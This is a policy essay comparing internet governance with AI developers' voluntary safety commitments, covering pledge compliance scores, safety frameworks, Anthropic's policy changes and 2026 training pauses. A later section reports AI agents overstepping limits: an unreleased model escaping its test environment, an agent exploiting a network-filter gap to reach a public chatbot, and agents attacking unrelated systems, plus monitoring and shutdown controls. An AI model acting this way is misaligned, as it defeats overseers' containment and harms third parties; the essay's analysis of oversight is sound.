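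The comparison is unusually clean because the technology barely changed, although the rule became narrower. Global Privacy Control mainly concerns the sale and sharing of data, while many campaigners had wanted Do Not Track to limit collection too. California also has to find violations before it can punish them. Still, a company that ignores Global Privacy Control now risks a penalty, whereas the text of Do Not Track did not require anyone who received the signal to act on it.

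In 2014 NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that had overseen ICANN, brought companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. The talks had neither a gatekeeper nor a serious threat of federal law behind them. That year Tene and Hughes reported a concern about NTIA's talks in general, that companies would feel obliged to attend but would not fear enforcement, and so might agree only to something vague or narrow.

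In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups walked out. They said companies would not agree that they needed permission even to identify a stranger on the street by name. The remaining participants carried on and published voluntary guidelines a year later, with no general requirement to get permission. The companies lost some credibility when the privacy groups left but could finish without them, whereas the Do Not Track standard had no hope of working once advertisers left those talks.

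An Illinois law achieved more than these talks. Since 2008, it had required companies to get consent before collecting face scans, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it.

### Domain names under law and contract

For years, ICANN's contracts required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish each owner's name, address, email and telephone number. European privacy officials objected from at least 2003, but ICANN's participants argued without agreeing on a solution. On 17 May 2018, ICANN adopted temporary rules that let registrars hide most personal details. Eight days later, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

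ICANN also sued a German registrar that planned to stop collecting some of the contact details ICANN's contract required. A court in Bonn refused to order the registrar to collect them. ICANN could threaten to end a registrar's accreditation, which the company needs to sell names in .com and many other domains, but it could not make its contract override European law. The change protected domain owners' privacy but hindered investigators, who had used the public records to trace fraud.

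ICANN's contracts have more effect where no law conflicts with them. Since April 2024 they have required registrars and top-level domain operators to act promptly on good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or certain other abuses. Previously registrars had to investigate complaints and respond appropriately, which left them more room to do nothing. In July 2024 ICANN issued a formal breach notice to the company that runs .top over its handling of phishing reports.

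The companies negotiated these new terms with ICANN and voted for them, so many were probably already doing what the terms require. The terms matter most for the companies that weren't. A careful registrar may well support a rule that makes careless rivals bear the same costs.

| Case | Who could shut a company out? | Was there a law, or the threat of one? | What did companies do? |
|---|---|---|---|
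| Website certificates | Browser makers | No | Issuers accepted a limit most had voted against; Symantec and Entrust sold up |
| Do Not Track | Browser makers could have blocked trackers, but most did not | A US bill, which never passed | Most ignored the signal |
| Global Privacy Control | Nobody | California law in force | Businesses must honour it or risk a penalty |
| US facial recognition talks | Nobody | No serious federal threat | Wrote guidelines without the privacy groups |
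| Public records of domain owners | ICANN, but the law overrode its contracts | EU law in force from 2018 | Hid most personal details |
| Domain abuse | ICANN | Mainly a contract | Accepted a duty to act on good evidence |

### Why a shared protocol is easier than a safety rule

The internet's most successful standards did not need a gatekeeper. Suppose two companies make AI agents that need to exchange messages, and each can choose format X or Y. Each earns 3 if the formats match and nothing if they don't. A company that expects its rival to use X will also use X and has no reason to cheat. In the earlier game about safety tests, however, a developer that expected its rival to test did better by shipping early.

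Companies therefore benefit from following a shared protocol, but they often benefit from breaking a safety rule. If a company's software departs from the internet's basic protocols, even in secret, its messages don't arrive. But a company that secretly skips a test for biological-weapons risks saves time and money, and its model works just as well for customers.

Do Not Track was hard because it combined a protocol with a restraint on companies. Engineers could agree on how a browser should send the signal, since everyone benefits from sending it the same way, but the dispute over what advertisers must do when they received it was about money. Certificates combine a protocol and a restraint in a similar way, but browser makers had both the means and the motive to enforce the restraint.

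Some AI safety work is also mostly coordination. Developers could agree on a common format for reporting accidents, or on how to describe test results so that buyers can compare them. An engineering body could set these standards well, but they would not ensure that a developer reports an embarrassing accident.

### Calls for an "IETF for AI"

In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, called for an "IETF for AI". They want common ways for models, agents and tools from different companies to work together, and neutral registries for things such as agents' identities. They also want AI systems to cope better with failure, for example by having a backup agent ready.

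These are sensible aims, and companies have commercial reasons to pursue most of them. An agent that can't communicate with other companies' agents is less useful, and customers dislike systems that fail without warning. But nothing in the proposal would make a developer delay a dangerous model. Cerf and Tatipamula make a good case for solving coordination problems, but the IETF's success is not evidence that a similar body could enforce restraint.

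In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) drew different lessons from the internet, arguing that AI governance should include many kinds of participants, involve poorer countries from the start and give civil society groups a voice. Broader participation can uncover harms that companies would overlook, but it did not give the privacy groups any power over facial recognition companies that disagreed with them.

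An exchange on the website CircleID in early 2026 took up the same subject. It began with questions from Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant, in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. One was whether technical governance matters if the large AI companies can operate without common standards.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, argued in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN depended on unusual conditions. The US government wanted to hand over control, engineers had spent years discussing how to run the system, and people wanted a single internet. ICANN also managed names that had to be unique, and fees from those names paid for its work. Hardly anyone wants a single AI, and many governments see having their own as a source of independence. Mok still thought AI governance should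 borrow the internet's practice of sharing power with people outside governments and large companies.

Sophia Bekele, whose company had applied to run the .africa domain, answered him in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She pointed to cases applicants had brought against ICANN through its independent review process. Her company won its case but did not get the domain. In another case, she wrote, a panel ordered ICANN to pay the winner $235,000, but ICANN still rejected the winner's applications. She concluded that AI needs a new institution whose decisions lead to real remedies.

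Bekele and Mok agreed on more than her article suggests. She criticised Mok for holding up ICANN as a model, and he replied that he had argued the opposite. She then quoted a 2024 post in which he called it a "potential model". By March 2026, at least, neither thought AI governance should copy ICANN. They still disagreed about how well ICANN had treated people outside it.

Bekele has a personal stake in the .africa dispute, and her list leaves out .xxx, whose applicant eventually got its domain after winning a review. Her cases are better evidence about whether ICANN answers for its mistakes than about whether it can restrain companies. They are still a useful warning for anyone designing a private gatekeeper for AI, because a developer wrongly shut out of the market would need an appeal that could restore its access.

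### Who could be a gatekeeper for AI?

In the comments on McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld argued that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root zone. People can copy an open model, modify it and run it themselves. He thought the most likely points of control were computing power, the platforms that distribute software, government purchasing and systems for certifying compliance. He doubted that these would give tight control, because open models already run on an ordinary graphics card. This is a strong objection to controlling small models already in circulation, but it applies less to the next frontier model, which its developer can train only with a vast amount of computing power.

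Every frontier developer needs advanced chips, and Nvidia, the largest supplier, could refuse to sell its newest ones to a developer that ignored safety rules. But Nvidia profits when developers compete to train larger models, and refusing one of its biggest customers would cost it far more than removing a certificate issuer costs a browser maker. The developer could also keep using the chips it had already bought, and Google designs its own. A chip maker is therefore unlikely to act unless a government requires it to, as with export controls.

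Cloud providers could act faster, since they can cut off computing that a developer is already using. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers that rent their computers, so they would be punishing companies they partly own. Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so a competitor that either cut off on safety grounds could plausibly accuse it of using safety as an excuse. Cloud providers could not cut off developers that own their data centres.

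Large buyers, such as governments and banks, have less to lose by rejecting a developer's model. A bank can usually buy a similar one from another developer, much as a website can switch certificate issuers. It also has its own reasons to demand evidence that a model is reliable and keeps data private, but less reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mainly affect strangers.

Buyers also lack the leverage Apple had. With 18% of the browser market, Apple could make a certificate nearly worthless to every website. If buyers responsible for 18% of a developer's sales refused its model, the developer could keep selling to everyone else. Buyers would need to act together, or be as large as the US government, to have a comparable effect.

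An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing accidents, because it pays for them. It could charge careful developers less, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer did, and demand inspections before offering cover. But it cares only about losses it might have to pay for, and it can exclude AI accidents from its policies. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless its customers or the law require it, as federal law did for American nuclear operators.

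## Have AI developers kept the promises they made?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. This was the first big joint pledge by AI developers, and no insurer, chip maker or large buyer enforced it. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

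The companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The companies also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

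The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company would not break its promises by releasing a model that only matched its rivals'. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the pledges might guide a future law or forestall one, since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were already complying. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), a policy executive at Mozilla, called the pledges a "handshake agreement" that companies were very likely to break. Griffin objected that nobody could penalise a company for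 breaking them and that no organisation was responsible for checking compliance.

### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House pledge assigned no one to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 items, keeping the original wording, and gave each company one point or none for each item. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreeing on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

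The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

The companies had promised a detailed red-teaming programme, drawing on independent experts, for every major release that the pledge covered. To award the point for external red-teaming, the researchers wanted evidence of an organised exercise devoted to it, including a description of what the outsiders did.

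Adobe did not get the point for red-teaming. It worked with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, but a bounty does not count as red-teaming under the rubric. Amazon did not get the point either, because the study found no relevant evidence, although it notes elsewhere that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results. Stability AI got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. Anthropic also got one point, for joining that challenge and working with outside biosecurity experts.

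A company could therefore earn a point by publishing evidence that it did something of the kind it promised, even if it did not keep the whole promise. One event in 2023 could not have covered every later release, and the Stability AI model the study scored came out in 2024.

### The strongest and weakest promises

The table gives the average score for each commitment, along with the items that the most and the fewest companies satisfied.

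| Commitment | Average score | Item most companies met | Item fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Marking pictures (15 of 16) | Marking sound (14) |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Reporting capabilities (16) | Reporting safety evaluations (5) |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Doing safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
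| Share information about risks | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-team models | 35% | Using outside red-teamers (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bounty (7) | Setting up a new bounty or prize (4) |
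| Protect model weights | 23% | Storing weights securely (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but that score overstates their performance. Half of the 16 made no models that produce either, and the researchers gave them the points automatically. Salesforce, for example, earned 15 points, four of them for marking material that its main models could not create. It scored 42% on the other 26 items. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84% on this commitment, so it remains the strongest of the eight commitments.

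Companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging either 23% or 17% depending on how Palantir is scored. Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks in their detailed scores, which produces the higher average, but their summary lists it among the companies with none.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the two-month difference explains little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the July group's existing business practices were closer to what the pledge required.

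Being a large developer with a safety team probably mattered more than signing early. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, and took the top six places. Membership counted as evidence on two of the information-sharing items, but those items could account for only about seven percentage points of the members' 34-point lead over the other companies.

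The selection problem applies here too, because nobody scored the same companies before the pledge or scored similar companies that never signed.

### A deadline that anyone could check

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. This group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which repeated most of the White House promises and added a new one, that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

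A framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. A company that could not bring the risk below the threshold would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons. The text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

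Several companies met the February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks by a few days at most. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, reports that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had just published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. xAI's was only a draft, and it published the final version in August 2025, six months late.

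Four more companies signed after Seoul, making 20 in all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are also missing from METR's list. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

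The Seoul pledge required almost nothing new of some signatories, because companies had begun publishing frameworks of this kind in September 2023. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft launched theirs around the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the pledge made them act sooner than they otherwise would have. But they may also have been preparing for the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. Publishing a framework is also easier for a company than delaying a model.

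Developers were slower to keep a promise to give outsiders access to unreleased models. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only White House signatories that Wang and colleagues credited with agreements letting the equivalent American institute examine their models directly.

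### Grading the frameworks

Publishing a framework is only part of what the companies promised, and a framework can be too vague to commit its owner to anything. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

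All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Yet a company that copied the best existing approach to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the weakness was therefore not due to a lack of workable ideas.

These scores measure the frameworks against SaferAI's deliberately ambitious standard, not compliance with the Seoul text, so a company could satisfy much of that text and still score low. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many of the companies' thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, which makes that assessment very hard. Some companies that published on time had therefore probably still not delivered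 what they promised.

The Future of Life Institute's newest grades, from July 2026, come from seven outside experts who judged nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

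Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which had not, both received failing grades. Neither had published a framework. Z.ai, which had also signed, and Alibaba, which had not, both received a D-. The experts gave a little credit for signing, but one dismissed such signatures as generic.

Both gradings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top for their frameworks, but the gradings are not independent, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. SaferAI had also graded an older version of Anthropic's framework. By the time of the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

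Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

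### Which promises do companies keep?

One explanation is that companies keep the promises that also serve their business. The White House commitment on public reporting is a fairly clean test of this. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations for severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The commitment called for all three to be made public, so a difference in visibility to outsiders cannot explain the gap. A list of capabilities helps sell a model, whereas a bad test result may put customers off.

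Companies also seem more likely to keep promises that outsiders can easily check. Anyone could see whether a company had met the framework deadline, and 12 of the 20 companies eventually produced a framework of some kind. The other eight did not, even though their breach was public. A public breach hurts a company only if somebody it depends on objects, and the customers of Mistral or Samsung may never have heard of the Seoul commitments.

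There is less support for the idea that making a promise precise leads companies to keep it. The promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it is one of the most precise in the White House text, and at most four companies got the point for it. The promise to "protect children" is among the vaguest, and 11 companies got the point. Meta got it for its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for useful steps regardless of what else a company was doing.

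Vague wording mostly makes a score hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. This would make a breach easier to prove, though it would give companies no new reason to comply. They also thought the White House had asked the same things of companies in very different businesses. Protecting model weights matters little for a company that mostly uses other developers' models, so some low scores may reflect a promise that didn't suit the company.

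### When silence counts as failure

The main objection to the White House scores is that companies got no points for promises they kept privately, even though only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. The researchers acknowledged this, but argued that companies that had made such public promises should be willing to show how they kept them.

The objection is strongest for model weights. Developers have a business reason to guard their weights whether or not they promised to, because a stolen model would be a serious loss. They also have a reason not to publish details of their defences, which could help thieves. The low score may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect, although at least one company published something on each item.

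A lack of public evidence is a much stronger sign of a broken promise for bug bounties than for measures a company could take privately, because bounties work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports, and it is hard to see why they would hide such a scheme. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, so any that did not publish one broke that promise.

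Scores based on documents can also be too generous, since a company may not do what it has written. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Because they graded the frameworks at face value, they could not tell whether a company with a detailed document was actually more careful than one with a thin document. The Future of Life Institute likewise had to assume that official company reports were true. In its 2026 survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but no outsider confirmed this.

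Companies judge their own compliance generously. Meta counted the material it had published about its models as fulfilling its promise to share information, but the promise was to share information beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

Information sharing is still difficult to judge three years after the pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to warn one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

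Wang and colleagues suggested that each signatory publish a report six months after a pledge, describing what it had done about every promise and whether it had changed its behaviour. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. A page like that makes claims easier to check but does not independently verify them.

### A trial run for law?

Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their associations long before regulators wrote them into rules. On this view, companies find out which practices work, the good ones become normal, and legislators can then require them with less risk of a serious mistake. A common practice may also affect lawsuits before any new law passes, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its field.

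If a pledge serves as a trial for legislation, it can be useful even when many signatories break it. But legislators can learn from the trial only if somebody records the results. The White House pledge had no system to record them, so outside researchers had to use scattered web pages to reconstruct what companies had done. The Seoul pledge was a better trial because it produced documents that officials could read, compare and copy.

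Safety frameworks have become part of the law. California requires large frontier developers to publish them, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. Legislators also took up incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. The view that voluntary commitments are a trial run for law fits incident reporting less well, since at least one leading developer had no written rule for legislators to copy.

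Wildeford himself doubts that habits will turn into rules fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to make that change, and it could learn from crashes that killed a limited number of people.

The White House commitments were supposed to end when a law covered the same issues, but Congress has still not passed such a law at the federal level. The pledge may have helped to forestall one, as Morrison Foerster thought possible, but American politics was deadlocked for other reasons too.

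A law that codifies a voluntary practice can also keep its weaknesses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. If a framework says only that the developer "may consider" a pause, the state has very little to enforce.

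## What happens to a promise when keeping it means falling behind rivals?

Anthropic once made a promise that could have caused it to lose its place among the leading developers. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set precautions for each level. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. By May 2025 the promise was more specific. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would stop training any equally capable model until the security was ready. If no interim measure could make the existing model safe enough, it would delete the weights.

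Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised instead to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to keep a public list of safety goals. It will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

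### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the two-developer game, the careful developer is the company that tests alone and gets the worst payoff. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen.

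In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time a slower laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that some precautions for future models, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

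In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to another problem with the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything more in return.

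They became more positive on reflection, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They added that if the problem really was collective, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

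Anthropic's account partly supports both sides. The company credits the old policy with making it develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and says it put that level of safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. (That same month it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the risks at that level did not call for protection against them.) The promise seems to have changed the company's behaviour while the cost of keeping it was reasonable. Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels it expected to cost much more.

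### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

In 2023 Anthropic rejected the excuse that its rivals were just as dangerous, explaining in a footnote to its first policy that accepting it could lead to a "race to the bottom". According to Williams and Freund, the company left itself an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause was therefore already conditional when Anthropic dropped it. Many people had understood it as binding, and Williams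 and Freund think the company failed to correct them.

Other developers wrote similar clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

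The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. The company could therefore decline to adopt them even if no rival had released a dangerous model. Meta's framework of the same month set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might no longer meet the threshold.

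Such clauses make a promise easier to give, because the developer can respond if a competitor undercuts it. But when several developers have them, one careless release could loosen safeguards at all the others. OpenAI's conditions limit that risk better than Google DeepMind's wording, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

Anthropic's February policy reversed the company's own clause. The company now starts from weaker promises and strengthens them in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them.

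Neither promise covers the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which several developers are close together and one is careless. Applying the second promise also requires detailed knowledge of every competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. Since April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is the kind of tentative wording that SaferAI's graders marked down.

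### The pauses of 2026

When Anthropic changed its policy, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved. Within ten months, OpenAI had changed its policy twice and Anthropic once.

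Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The three pauses stopped different parts of this work.

| Pause | Length | Trigger | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Some reinforcement learning |
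| OpenAI, September | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. The September incident was less serious than the earlier one. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 gives OpenAI's account in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the network filters and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with stronger measures against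 such behaviour. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as usual.

OpenAI turned part of this emergency response into standing rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline, and OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. These rules may burden the company more over time than an 11-day pause, though it can change them whenever it likes.

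On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Anthropic's delay was the longest, and the company said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, presented these steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier,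 Part 2* and still rejected a complete halt to AI development. Smaller-scale research continued, and customers could still use the existing models.

Pausing pretraining for six weeks puts a developer at a real disadvantage. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the benefit to everyone else may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

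The two figures are compatible because one measures Anthropic's schedule and the other measures the whole field's. The forecasters estimate that Anthropic gives up between two and three weeks for every day the world gains, because its rivals and its own researchers keep working. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so its exact size is uncertain. It also leaves out any benefit to the world if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model safer, which was the stated purpose.

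None of the three pauses is a clear case of a company keeping a promise. OpenAI's framework may have played a part, since it required safeguards during development for capabilities the company rated critical. The title of OpenAI's September announcement also referred to "cyber-critical capabilities". But both of OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents.

OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve customers.

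Neither of the clauses that require a delay seems to have applied to Anthropic. Amodei said that developers are only months apart, so it is hard to argue that his company had a clear lead, and nobody had shown that all its rivals were safer. Anthropic therefore appears to have held back further in November than its policy required, nine months after it withdrew the promise to do so.

### Could rivals slow down together?

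If the leading developers all stopped for six weeks, each would lose much less ground, and the delay to dangerous capabilities should be longer. Several people with influence over them have supported something like this. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

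Amodei published his own plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Under his plan, developers would first admit independent evaluators, then agree on common standards and limits within democratic countries, and finally seek an understanding with governments such as China's.

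Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone equally tends to protect whoever is ahead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms, but it does not make a slowdown a bad idea.

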